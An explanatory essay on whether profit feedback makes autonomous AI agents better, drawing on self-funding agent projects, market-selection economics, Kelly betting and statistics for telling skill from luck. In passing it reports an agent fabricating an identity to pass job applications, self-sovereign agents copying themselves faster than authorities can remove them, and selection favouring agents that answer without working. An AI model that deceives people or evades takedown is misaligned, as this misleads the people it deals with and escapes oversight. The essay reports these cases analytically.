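# Does profit feedback improve automated agents over time?

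## The claim that profit will make AI agents better

Automated agents are programs that act over many steps without a person approving each one. Some trade securities, some bid for advertising space, and some write software and sell it. Many handle money, so each has a running total of its gains and losses. Profit feedback is any process in which those gains and losses affect which agents exist later or how they behave. Trading firms, advertisers and the operators of blockchain arbitrage bots (programs that exploit price differences between cryptocurrency exchanges) have worked with such feedback for years, but it is newer for agents built on large language models.

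Some forecasts of AI progress give profit feedback a large role. An agent that must cover its own costs shuts down if it doesn't earn enough. Agents that do earn enough can pay for copies of themselves, the copies differ a little, and the better copies earn more. After enough rounds, the agents should be much better than the first ones, even though nobody planned the improvement. The strongest form of the claim adds that software should go through this process faster than animals or firms do, because a program can be copied in minutes and a parent agent can write what it has learned directly into its child's instructions. Nobody has to design a test either, because customers judge the work by deciding whether to pay for it.

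### Two versions of the claim

Conway Research's *Automaton* is an attempt to build such an agent. Its creator, Sigil Wen, released it as open-source software in February 2026. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), the aim is for each agent to earn enough to cover its own costs. A person starts the program and gives it a founding instruction, called a "genesis prompt". The program then creates a cryptocurrency wallet and gets access to rented computing. On each turn, a language model receives the agent's identity, balance and history, chooses an action, runs it and reads the result. The agent can build websites, register domains and pay for its own model calls.

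An agent's credit balance determines how well it runs. An agent with enough credit uses a leading model. When credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks. At a critical level it cuts model use to a minimum and looks for any source of revenue, and at zero it stops. This complicates the claim that profit will make agents better, because an agent that loses money early, for whatever reason, becomes less capable when it most needs to earn. A successful agent rents a new machine, funds a child agent's wallet and writes the child's genesis prompt. It can also edit its own code and tools while running. Conway Research writes that "selection pressure decides which lineages survive."

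Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present the second version in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper published in March. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires the resources it needs to operate and requires no continuing human participation. They describe such agents as a near-term possibility whose risks should be analyzed, and say they do not advocate building them. They break the process into steps.

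The agent first earns, for instance from freelance work, published content or trading, and receives the money in a wallet that it controls. It then pays its bills. It is self-funding when expected revenue over some period, E[R], at least equals its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C(model calls) + C(tools) + C(cloud servers) + C(transaction fees) + C(failures and retries)

This condition applies to averages, so an agent that meets it can still go broke in a bad month. Qu and colleagues therefore have the agent hold reserves.

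An agent with a surplus copies itself by renting another server and sending over its code, keys and memory. The lineage persists if new copies start faster than platforms and authorities take old ones down. In the last step, adaptation, the agent monitors its profits, failures and account bans, proposes a change to its strategy or code, tests and deploys the change, and reverts it if results get worse.

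Whether profit improves agents depends partly on who holds the money. Qu and colleagues describe copies with separate wallets, copies that share one wallet with the developer, and copies that pay the developer a kind of tax. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to come first. But a shared wallet lets a losing copy keep running on what a winning copy earned, which weakens the pressure that is supposed to make agents better.

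### What such agents have earned

There seems to be no reliable record of Automaton's earnings. Conway Research gives no earnings figures in the project's documentation. AI Explorer's blog post *Automaton* reports more than 18,000 agent registrations within days of launch, a measure of people's interest, but no revenue for any of the agents.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) provides a much better record. The researchers ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent was organised around its own survival, started with $600, and was meant to run until the money was gone. No agent earned enough to continue, and from 9 May the researchers kept them going with an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent, sami, had compiled and put on sale. The researchers count this as the first income an agent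 earned outside any task they had assigned.

Sami's own blog gives a different tally. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, samiopenlife lists a single $50 contract in the second week and nothing after it: one publishing platform banned the account, another suspended it, and a marketplace for agents rejected every bid. The $2,370 is exactly 79 days at $30 a day, so it looks more like a budget than an audited bill, and it does not match the allowance in the paper. By either tally, income covered about 2% of costs at best.

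The remaining evidence is thinner:

- Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and made roughly $200 in a week. That is ten cents a post, before any costs.
- Chopra, in *Asking agents to make money to survive*, told two agents in a simulated internet to earn or "die". Neither earned anything. Both also wrote in their reasoning that the world around them was a simulation, which makes their behaviour hard to interpret.
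- Build or Die's *The Graveyard* is a public list of 66 stopped agents from a platform where agents run on a deposit. It leaves out the survivors, so it yields no survival rate, and users had shut some of the 66 down themselves.

Masumori and colleagues attribute these limited results partly to the agents, because models that can solve the problems they are given are much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep them running. They also blame phone verification and CAPTCHA tests, which shut out non-human users. Qu and colleagues also cite platform rules as an obstacle. In an April revision, they wrote that there is still "limited evidence" of agents functioning as economically autonomous entities over extended periods. It is unclear whether today's agents could cover their own costs, because besides completing projects they would have to find clients, get past sign-up pages and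 spend less than they are paid.

None of this tests whether profit improves agents, because these agents made almost no profit and the feedback came only from failures. Better tests have to come from settings where automated agents make money.

### Three processes and three meanings of "improve"

When people say that such agents will evolve, they usually run together three processes.

- Economic selection is profit feedback acting on a population. Profitable agents gain capital or copies and unprofitable ones lose them. No individual agent has to change at all.
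- Learning from returns is profit feedback acting inside one agent, which updates its parameters, prompt or memory from its own results. An automaton that loses money on a web service and rewrites its code in response is doing this.
- Redesign is profit feedback acting through people, who rebuild or replace an agent after seeing how it did.

Redesign is easy to mistake for selection or learning. Masumori and colleagues kept adding memory systems, sensors and tools to their agents during the run, often at the agents' request, and removed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation. The agents became more active, but the researchers say they cannot cleanly separate what emerged from what they changed. Agents can also improve without any feedback from their own profits. Automatons can upgrade to newer language models and may immediately become far more capable, even though their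 profits and losses did nothing to produce those models. The abilities of such agents would probably rise steeply over 2026 even if selection and learning contributed nothing.

"Improve" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an agent makes more profit, has more skill in one market, or has more capability, meaning what it can do across tasks and conditions. Suppose two bots compete for the same 100 price gaps a day, each worth $10. The faster bot takes 70 and the slower one takes 30, earning $300. If the faster bot's owner shuts it down for unrelated reasons, the slower bot takes all 100 gaps and earns $1,000 a day. Its profit has more than tripled, but its code has not changed, so it has no more skill or capability than before. Economic selection would still reward it with capital and copies. Profit can also fall while skill rises. If the slower bot had become twice as fast in the week that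 three faster rivals arrived, it would have been a better bot but made less money. And if all of its speed came from knowing the quirks of one exchange, the gain in skill would not help it anywhere else.

### Selection without understanding

The theory behind economic selection comes from biology. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the argument. Individuals in a population must differ (variation), different types must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and offspring must resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce (inheritance). Lewontin required no particular mechanism of inheritance, so a copied prompt meets the condition as well as a gene does. He also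 did not require a struggle over scarce resources. If two bacterial strains have more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still comes to make up the larger share of the population.

If the three conditions hold, the population will change, but Lewontin did not say that it will get better at anything an onlooker cares about.

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes software for servers that share media files, pay their own rent in Bitcoin and start new servers when they have enough money. Dogariu and Pouwelse tested it on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace. On simulated income, the fleet kept 40 to 80 servers alive over 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. Each child inherited one trait, caution, with a small random change. Caution set how many days of rent a server had to have left after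 paying for a child, from 81 for the least cautious to 114 for the most. Contrary to Dogariu and Pouwelse's expectation, cautious lineages survived pauses in income no better than others. Less cautious lineages multiplied faster in good times, so selection favoured low caution. The fleet met all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but the servers became no better at sharing files.

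Economists had the idea of market selection long before AI agents existed. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a market selects firms that make positive profits, whatever reasoning, if any, produced the profits. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and they look farsighted although they were just lucky. If someone moves the petrol to another road, different travellers start moving, and the pattern of travel changes even though no traveller has changed course.

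Alchian's argument is the best support for the claim, because it means that profit feedback needs neither a clever designer nor clever agents. But Alchian also warned that profit goes to whoever does better than the competitors actually present: "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits." The bot whose rival had left profited in this way. Nor does long survival prove skill. In an example Alchian took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing.

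Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, simulated Alchian's blind market with language models. Twenty agents answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They all ran the same model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Every answer earned 100 units. One market fined wrong answers 500 units, so an agent lost money if it got more than one in five wrong. The other market did not fine errors but charged agents for each token (roughly, each word fragment) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a language model created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Nobody told the agents or the rewriting model the market's rules for payments and charges.

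Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market, where errors cost money. It fell from 37% to 10% in the second, which charged for words, and the late prompts there included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In a control with random removals, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That change was not statistically significant, but the rewriting itself may account for part of the first market's rise. Selection produced the rest, without any understanding on the agents' part. The second market selected just as effectively, but it made the agents nearly useless at arithmetic. People disagree about whether AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions outside such experiments.

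### The five premises

For profit feedback to produce steadily more capable agents, five things have to be true.

1. Money flows to better agents. An agent with an edge, meaning an expected profit above what an uninformed competitor would make in the same market, has to gain capital or copies, and losing agents have to lose them. A backer who tops up a losing agent breaks this link, as does a user who shuts down a promising one.
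2. Results reveal who is better soon enough. The record has to separate skill from luck before the good agent runs out of money or someone copies the wrong one. Borel's coin-tossers are a reason to doubt that this happens quickly.
3. Markets stay similar long enough. If the petrol moves every month, last month's survivors are a poor guide to who should travel next.
4. Profit rewards capability and not something else. A rival's exit, a readiness to copy early and a habit of answering without working have all served as substitutes in the cases above. Deception may be another: one of Chopra's agents invented a name, a birth date and a work history to get past job applications.
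5. Improved variants keep appearing, and their gains carry over to other tasks. Selection can only choose among the variants it has. Dogariu and Pouwelse's servers could inherit more or less caution and nothing else, so no amount of selection would have made them better at a second thing.

The three processes depend on these premises to different degrees. Economic selection depends heavily on the second, since it acts on little besides an agent's balance. Engineers who redesign an agent can read its logs and test it on old data, so they can learn something even from a month when luck mostly determined the profits. But in that case much of the improvement comes from the engineers, and profit mainly pays their salaries and helps them decide roughly where to look. The forecast that agents will get better by themselves requires all five premises to hold without anyone's help. The forecast that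 profitable agents will attract more money and more engineers is much more plausible, and it implies progress at the speed of engineering.

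## How profit moves money towards better agents

The first of the five premises has the strongest theory behind it. In an idealised betting market, money flows from worse forecasters to better ones. A formula gives the speed, but it holds only for agents that size their bets in a particular way.

### Kelly betting

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who receives advance tips over an unreliable wire and can still bet at the old odds. Suppose the tips are right 55% of the time and each bet pays even money. Betting everything each time maximises the gambler's expected wealth, which grows by 10% a bet and reaches 2.6 times the starting sum after ten bets. But a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing, and the probability of winning all ten bets is about 1 in 400.

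Kelly had the gambler stake a fixed fraction f of current wealth instead. W wins and L losses then multiply the starting sum by (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L, so the long-run growth per bet, in logarithms, is

0.55 ln(1 + f) + 0.45 ln(1 − f)

This growth rate is largest at f = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. With a 10% stake, wealth grows by about 0.005 nats (natural-logarithm units), or about 0.5%, per bet. With a 20% stake, wealth no longer grows, even though every bet is still favourable. Kelly showed that a gambler who uses the best fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of one who uses any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

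Fees greatly reduce the gain from an edge this small. If the house keeps 5% of every payout, the best stake falls to 5% of wealth and growth falls by more than three-quarters. If it keeps more than about 9%, the gambler should not bet, even with good tips.

The same rule works in a prediction market, which sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. The price of a contract, p_m, serves as the market's probability for the event. An agent that puts the probability at p, above the price, should spend this fraction of its wealth on contracts:

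f = (p − p_m) / (1 − p_m)

If p is below the price, the agent should stake (p_m − p) / p_m of its wealth on the event not happening.

### Wealth as a record of past forecasts

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analyzed a market in which everyone bets this way. Each participant i holds a share w_i of the total wealth and has a belief p_i, the probability it acts on, which could be a fixed number in a program's code. Participants ignore their own effect on the price, and nobody takes a fee.

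The market clears when the winnings due to one side equal the stakes of the other. A dollar staked on the event at price p_m wins (1 − p_m) / p_m dollars if the event happens. Multiplying each optimist's stake by this amount cancels the 1 − p_m in the Kelly formula, and the condition becomes

Σ w_i (p_i − p_m) over the optimists = Σ w_i (p_m − p_i) over the pessimists

Because the shares add up to 1, rearranging gives p_m = Σ w_i p_i. The price is therefore the average belief, weighted by wealth.

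If the event happens, each participant's share changes from w_i to w_i × p_i / p_m. If it doesn't, the new share is w_i × (1 − p_i) / (1 − p_m). A participant's share therefore rises if the participant gave the actual result a higher probability than the market did.

These are the formulas of Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Suppose an observer thinks that one of the participants has the right model and starts by giving participant i a probability of w_i. After each result, the observer multiplies that probability by the probability that i's model gave to the result, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The observer's probabilities will always equal the participants' shares of wealth, so the market as a whole updates exactly by Bayes' rule, even though no participant has changed its own beliefs.

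Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 agents betting on an event with a true probability of 0.5. The agents started with equal wealth, and each had a random, fixed belief about that probability. Over 150 rounds, the price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely. After 15 rounds, the event had happened ten times, and the richest agents were those who put its probability near two-thirds. Their beliefs fitted the past rounds best but were poor predictions for round 16, because the true probability was still 0.5.

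The same arithmetic limits how far the market can fall behind its best member. Score each forecast by its log loss, which is ln(1/q) when the forecast gave probability q to what then happened. Let L be the market's total loss and L_i the total loss of participant i. After any number of rounds, i's share of the wealth is w_i × e^(L − L_i), where w_i is now its starting share. No share can be larger than 1, so

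L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i)

This bound holds for every participant, including the best one, and for any sequence of results, even one that an adversary picked. The gap between the market's loss and the best participant's is a form of regret, which measures how much worse a forecaster did than some benchmark. If an agent starts with a thousandth of the wealth, the market's total loss can exceed the agent's by at most 6.9 nats, however long the market runs. That is a tiny amount per round over 100,000 rounds, but the bound guarantees very little over the first thousand. In that time, a price stuck at 0.50 when the true probability is 0.55 loses only about 5 nats more than a price of 0.55 would, so a market that had learned nothing would usually meet the bound too.

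### How long it takes

Suppose that an event has a true probability of 0.55 in every round. One agent believes 0.55 and starts with a thousandth of the wealth, and all the others believe 0.50. The price starts at 0.50005, so the accurate agent stakes about 10% of its money each time. Its wealth relative to everyone else's grows on average by

0.55 ln(0.55/0.50) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.50) ≈ 0.0050 nats a round

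This quantity is the relative entropy between the truth and the belief of 0.50, which measures how wrong that belief is. More generally, *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) shows that the wealth ratio of two agents with fixed beliefs grows at a rate equal to the difference between their relative entropies.

To hold as much as all the others together, the accurate agent has to multiply its relative wealth by 999, which is a gain of 6.9 nats. At 0.0050 nats a round, that takes about 1,380 rounds. The calendar time depends on how often the agent can bet:

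| Truth and skilled agent's belief (others believe 0.50) | Starting share | Rounds to parity | At one bet per trading day | At one bet per 12-second block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1/1,000 | 1,380 | 5.5 years | 4.6 hours |
| 0.55 | 1/1,000,000 | 2,760 | 11 years | 9.2 hours |
| 0.51 | 1/1,000 | 34,500 | 137 years | 4.8 days |

The last column is for a blockchain that adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, assuming each block brings a new, independent bet. That assumption is optimistic, but selection by profit could still be much faster in some markets than in others, taking an afternoon in one and most of a career in another.

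Having a small edge slows an agent much more than having little money at the start. Starting with a thousandth as much money only doubles the time an agent needs, but cutting its edge from five percentage points to one makes the process 25 times slower, because relative entropy shrinks roughly with the square of the edge.

All these times are averages, and results vary widely with luck. After 1,380 rounds, the agent's gain has a mean of 6.9 nats and a standard deviation of about 3.7. At the mean, the agent holds half the wealth, but it holds about 2% if its gain is one standard deviation lower and about 98% if its gain is one standard deviation higher. Winning 18 or 19 fewer of the 1,380 rounds is enough to reduce its share from half to 2%. The best agent in the market also has a 3% chance of holding a smaller share than it started with. How long an observer would need to tell that agent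 from a lucky one is a separate problem, which is harder when nobody knows the true probability.

Success also reduces the agent's profits. At parity the price has risen to 0.525, which is closer to the accurate agent's forecast. The agent's wealth now grows at about a quarter of the original rate, although its forecasts are no less accurate.

### Selection creates nothing

The market's forecasts improve over those 1,380 rounds because money moves between agents, not because any agent improves. If the best belief in the market had been 0.52, the price would have settled at 0.52, however long the market ran. Blume and Easley (2006) state the general result in *The Market Organism*. When traders have fixed beliefs and reinvest equally, selection cannot make prices more accurate than the best-informed trader. Steady improvement therefore still depends on another source of better variants.

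Selection can even make the market's forecasts worse. Suppose the truth is still 0.55 and two agents have equal wealth, one believing 0.50 and the other 0.61. Their errors nearly cancel, so the price starts at 0.555. But 0.50 is slightly closer to the truth in relative entropy, so that agent ends up with nearly all the money and the price drifts down to 0.50. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* criticizes the standard models because their markets, by selecting the most accurate agent, lose whatever they gained from balancing opposite biases. That gain can be large. In an online forecasting contest that Beygelzimer and colleagues cite, the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7% of participants.

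An agent can also learn from returns itself, without economic selection. A single program that starts with 100 candidate beliefs and reweights them by Bayes' rule makes the same forecasts as a market of 100 fixed agents, and no agent has to go broke. Such learning can be quite competitive. In the example above, an agent that starts with no idea of the probability and estimates it from the results falls about 3 nats behind an equally rich agent that knew the probability from the start, while the agents fixed at 0.50 fall 6.9 nats behind.

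Even a gap of three nats leaves the learner with about a twentieth of the other agent's wealth, and the gap keeps growing. Easley and colleagues prove that an agent keeps a share of the market in the long run only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. A learner whose regret grows with the logarithm of time does very well by the usual standards of machine learning, but its market share still shrinks to zero if it competes with a Bayesian agent that starts with a short list of hypotheses, one of which is right.

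But that Bayesian is fragile. Easley and colleagues show that if its list of hypotheses leaves out the truth, it loses everything to any learner whose average regret goes to zero. A single change in the true probabilities can also ruin it. This fragility is a serious problem for a claim about general capability, because in a market that stays the same, an agent can profit from having the right assumptions built in and drive out a rival that would have coped better anywhere else.

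### Saving, risk and outside money

The market selection hypothesis is the idea that markets eliminate traders with inaccurate beliefs. Economists have been finding exceptions to it for more than thirty years, and several apply to automated agents.

One exception concerns saving. In *The Market Organism*, a trader's long-run fate depends on a survival index:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy of the trader's beliefs

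For a Kelly trader, the discount factor is the fraction of wealth it reinvests each round. A trader's share of wealth shrinks towards zero if any other trader has a higher index. In the worked example, accuracy is worth 0.005 nats a round, so the accurate agent loses its whole advantage if it pays out 0.5% of its wealth each round and its rivals pay out nothing.

For software, such payouts include model calls and the owner's withdrawals. For an agent with $600, the starting sum for each OpenLife agent, the 0.5% limit is $3 a round. An agent that runs on a leading model could therefore forecast better than all its rivals and still lose ground to them if the forecasts bring in less than the model costs. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey of the field, similarly reports that traders who pay for information do not drive out their uninformed competitors.

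The survey also covers a model by Dutta and Radner of firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay. Such a firm pays its owners everything above a certain reserve. Eventually a run of losses exceeds the reserve and the firm goes bankrupt. In one of the arrangements that Qu and colleagues describe, an agent pays its developer a tax on profits. That agent could go bankrupt in the same way if the tax keeps its reserves small.

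A second exception arises because traders often stake only part of the Kelly amount, to reduce volatility or to allow for errors in their own beliefs. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to full Kelly betting with a belief between the trader's own and the market's. If the accurate agent stakes a fifth of the Kelly amount, it bets as if it believed 0.51, and its growth falls from 0.0050 to 0.0018 nats a round. An overconfident rival that believes 0.58 and stakes the full amount makes worse forecasts but grows faster, at 0.0032 nats a round.

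*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) showed that traders with false beliefs can earn higher expected returns than rational traders because they take on more risk. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) showed that such traders can also come to hold most of the wealth with a probability close to one, even though they take excessive risks and consume more.

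The 1991 model assumes that these traders do not affect prices, an assumption critics have focused on. Blume and Easley object in their survey that if traders with false beliefs held most of the money, prices would reflect those beliefs and rational traders might be able to exploit them. This happens in the betting example. The overconfident agent gets ahead while the price is near 0.50. Once it holds most of the money, the price is near 0.58, and the cautious agent starts to win back its losses by betting the other way.

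The objection does not fully rescue the hypothesis. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) models a market where everyone's trades affect prices and traders consume only at the end. If the traders bet like Kelly's gambler, the irrational one always vanishes. If they are more cautious than that, a moderately optimistic trader outlasts the rational one, because optimism offsets excessive caution and brings the portfolio closer to the one that grows fastest. Pessimists and extreme optimists still lose. A developer who copied the surviving trader would therefore copy its mistaken optimism along with its caution.

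Turnover also weakens selection. In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), new agents keep replacing old ones, and accurate agents die before they have had time to profit from their accuracy. The richest agents at any moment are those whose bold bets happened to succeed. If an accurate agent from the worked example made one bet per trading day and retired after a year, its share would typically have risen from 0.1% to about 0.35%. Few owners run the same version of a language-model agent for much longer than a year.

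If a backer from outside the market adds 0.5% to the losing agents' wealth each round, the subsidy cancels the accurate agent's advantage almost exactly. Kelly stated that his theory also requires the gambler to be able to reinvest profits. He contrasted this gambler with one whose wife allows him a dollar a week to bet and no reinvestment. The second gambler's money does not compound, so he should bet the dollar where the expected return is highest. The OpenLife agents were in a similar position once the researchers put them on $15 a day, because each day's budget no longer depended on the previous day's results.

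Outside investors might restore the link by backing only good agents, but they can misjudge which agents are good. Blume and Easley note in their survey that investors with incorrect expectations can finance firms that do not maximise profits. Whether such a firm survives then depends on whether its investors do. A poor agent could therefore last a long time if its backer is wealthy and has poor judgment.

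### Friedman's reply

In the classic defence of market selection, Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists can treat firms as if they maximised profits, because competition eventually removes those that do not, much like natural selection. Fama and Cootner extended the argument to investors in the 1960s. They argued that traders who forecast better than the rest accumulate wealth, and prices move towards their forecasts.

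Friedman's reply is correct under fairly strict conditions. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a version of it for complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible outcome. Their survey adds that total wealth must be bounded and that traders must discount the future at the same rate. Under these conditions, if at least one trader has correct beliefs, every trader who survives has them too, and attitudes to risk don't affect who survives.

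The reason is fairly simple when traders have different fixed beliefs. A trader who is certain that a coin lands heads 50% of the time considers any infinite sequence of tosses with 55% heads impossible, so they will sell all their claims to wealth in such sequences in exchange for wealth in sequences they consider possible. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, the trader has sold every claim that turns out to have value.

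The argument can fail when markets are incomplete. Optimists may push an asset's price so high that rational traders sensibly choose to spend their money now, and so save too little to survive. In a later working paper, Kogan, Ross and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis holds if either total resources or traders' relative risk aversion is bounded, and that it cannot be extended much beyond these conditions.

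The reply applies best to bots that trade against one another many times a day, reinvest their gains and have similar costs. It applies much less well to an agent that sells essays or writes code for clients. Such an agent can earn more by being better, but it cannot bet a tenth of its wealth on being better than its rivals, and a large balance does not make the next client pay more. It can spend the surplus on copies of itself, but the copies then compete for the same clients.

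There is encouraging evidence about the accuracy of prices in real prediction markets, but less about the flow of wealth between traders. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) examines Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, in its first month of election trading in 2024. The group whose trading looked most like political expression had 73% of its bets on Kamala Harris and earned the lowest returns. Money did move away from these traders, and in the national race Kalshi's prices were more accurate than every poll-based forecast. But a month is too short for that movement to explain the accuracy, which probably came from well-informed traders who arrived with enough money to set the price. On Polymarket, a larger exchange that records its trades on a blockchain, people can already copy the trades of wallets with a profitable history, which moves capital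 towards past winners much faster than compounding does. It is less clear whether those winners keep winning, and *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia, 2026) notes that systematic research on the question remains limited.

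## Telling a skilled agent from a lucky one

In the idealised betting market, money moves towards the accurate agent even if nobody can tell which agent that is. Most other profit feedback depends on a decision, such as an owner choosing which agent to copy, an investor choosing which one to fund, or an agent that edits its own code choosing whether to keep last month's change. All of them judge from a record of profits and losses, and luck can explain a large part of a typical record.

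### How long the record has to be

The usual summary of a trading record is the Sharpe ratio, S. It is the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly, what a short-term government bond pays) divided by the standard deviation of returns, both measured per year. An agent that beats the risk-free rate by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

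Call the average μ and the standard deviation σ. If returns in different periods are independent, luck typically shifts the average over T years by about σ/√T, which is called the standard error. Dividing μ by the standard error gives the t-statistic. As Harvey and Liu show in *Backtesting* (2013), it is just the Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of time:

t = μ / (σ/√T) = S√T

Researchers usually ask for a t-statistic of at least 2, which an agent without skill reaches about 2.3% of the time. Setting S√T equal to 2 gives the detection time, meaning how long an agent must run before its record separates skill from luck at that level of confidence:

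T = 4/S² years

| Sharpe ratio | Rough example | Detection time (4/S²) | Time for an 80% chance of t ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A broad stock index or an ordinary fund | 16 years | 32 years |
| 1 | A good hedge fund | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 | An outstanding fund that trades daily | 1 year | 2 years |
| 10 | A leading high-frequency trading firm | 10 trading days | 20 trading days |

The examples are approximate, and firms of the same kind differ widely. The last column is there because 4/S² is an average, and after that time a skilled agent still has only an even chance of having passed the test. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists ignoring this point as one of five common errors.

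An edge that sounds large can take decades to confirm. The trading blog Price Action Lab relays an example from the economist Kenneth French in which a manager who beats the market by 5 percentage points a year, with 20% volatility, needs 64 years to reach a t-statistic of 2.

An agent that passes the test can still be more likely lucky than skilled if few agents have an edge. Suppose that 10 agents in 1,000 have one. By the detection time, about 5 of those 10 have passed, but so have about 23 of the 990 without an edge, so about four out of five agents that pass are lucky. After twice that time, about 8 of the skilled agents have passed, but nearly three-quarters of all the agents that pass are still lucky.

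All these figures assume that returns follow a bell curve. Slides by López de Prado (QWAFAFEW, 2017) compare two funds with the same Sharpe ratio of 1.59. By his measure, the probability of real skill is 98.2% for the fund with bell-curve returns but 91.3% for the other, because extreme returns make its ratio less certain. The second fund would need a record about 2.4 times as long to give the same precision. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026) worked out how the error changes when calm and turbulent periods tend to persist.

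The worst case is an agent that makes small, steady gains and occasionally suffers a huge loss. Suppose it has a 99% chance of winning $1 each day and a 1% chance of losing $99. It has no edge, but it has a 37% chance of going 100 days without a loss, and no measure of past volatility would then reveal the danger. Economic selection would copy this agent before almost any competitor that lacks this hidden risk.

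How often an agent bets matters much more for telling skill from luck than how often its returns are recorded. Recording the same returns daily instead of monthly barely changes the standard error. If an agent makes n independent bets a year, each with an average gain of s standard deviations, its Sharpe ratio is s√n. It needs about 4/s² bets to reach a t-statistic of 2, so it gets there sooner if it bets more often with the same s.

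In the betting-market example, an agent that wins 55% of its even-money bets has an s of about 0.1 and needs 400 bets to show that it is skilled rather than lucky. That takes 19 months at one bet per trading day, or 80 minutes at one per 12-second block. An agent that wins 51% needs 10,000 bets, which take 40 years at the daily rate or 33 hours at one per block. Markets that settle quickly can therefore satisfy the second premise easily, but slow ones may never do so, especially if the agent's edge fades first.

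### The best of many

Economic selection picks the best performers from many agents, which makes luck a much bigger problem. If an owner tests ten strategies without skill, each with a 5% chance of looking significant in either direction, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Harvey and Liu consider a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over twenty years of monthly returns. That is strong evidence of skill if the strategy was the only one tried, but if it was the best of 200 independent attempts, the evidence is only as strong as a Sharpe ratio of 0.32 from a single attempt.

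*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calculates how good the luckiest of N strategies without skill should look in a backtest, which simulates how a strategy would have performed on past data. The same arithmetic applies to live agents. Measured over y years, the Sharpe ratio of a strategy without skill has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√y. Multiplying the N measured ratios by √y gives N draws, x₁ to x_N, from a standard bell curve, and M is the largest of these draws.

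A short argument bounds its average. For any positive number λ,

e^(λE[M]) ≤ E[e^(λM)] ≤ N e^(λ²/2)

The first inequality holds because the exponential function curves upwards. The second holds because e^(λM) is one of the N terms e^(λx), so it can't exceed their sum, and each term averages e^(λ²/2). Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/λ + λ/2. This is smallest at λ = √(2 ln N), so

E[M] ≤ √(2 ln N)

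Bailey and colleagues use a closer approximation:

E[M] ≈ 0.423 Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

Here Z⁻¹(q) is the level that a draw stays below with probability q. On average, one draw in N exceeds the first level. The second is a little higher, to allow for the occasional very large maximum. With N = 45, the levels are 2.01 and 2.40, so E[M] is about 2.24. On five years of data, the expected best ratio is 2.24/√5, or almost exactly 1. Someone who tries 45 independent strategies on five years of data should therefore expect the best one to have a Sharpe ratio of about 1, even if none of them works.

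The formula also gives a minimum backtest length, the years of data needed to keep the best skill-less strategy down to a given Sharpe ratio. For a ratio of 1, it is two years for 7 trials, five years for 45, about eleven for 1,000 and about 24 for a million. The requirement grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of trials, so a very strong edge can stand out even among many agents, though a weak one usually doesn't. If 18,000 agents without an edge (roughly the number that registered with *Automaton*) were trading, the luckiest would have a Sharpe ratio of about 14 after one month and about 4 after a year.

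Choosing the agent with the best record still helps, though less than that record suggests. Suppose one of a hundred agents has a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and the others have no edge. The skilled agent has about an 8% chance of having the best record after one year, and about a 32% chance after four. An owner who copies the leader after one year is about eight times as likely to choose the skilled agent as someone who picks at random, but will usually copy one that was merely lucky.

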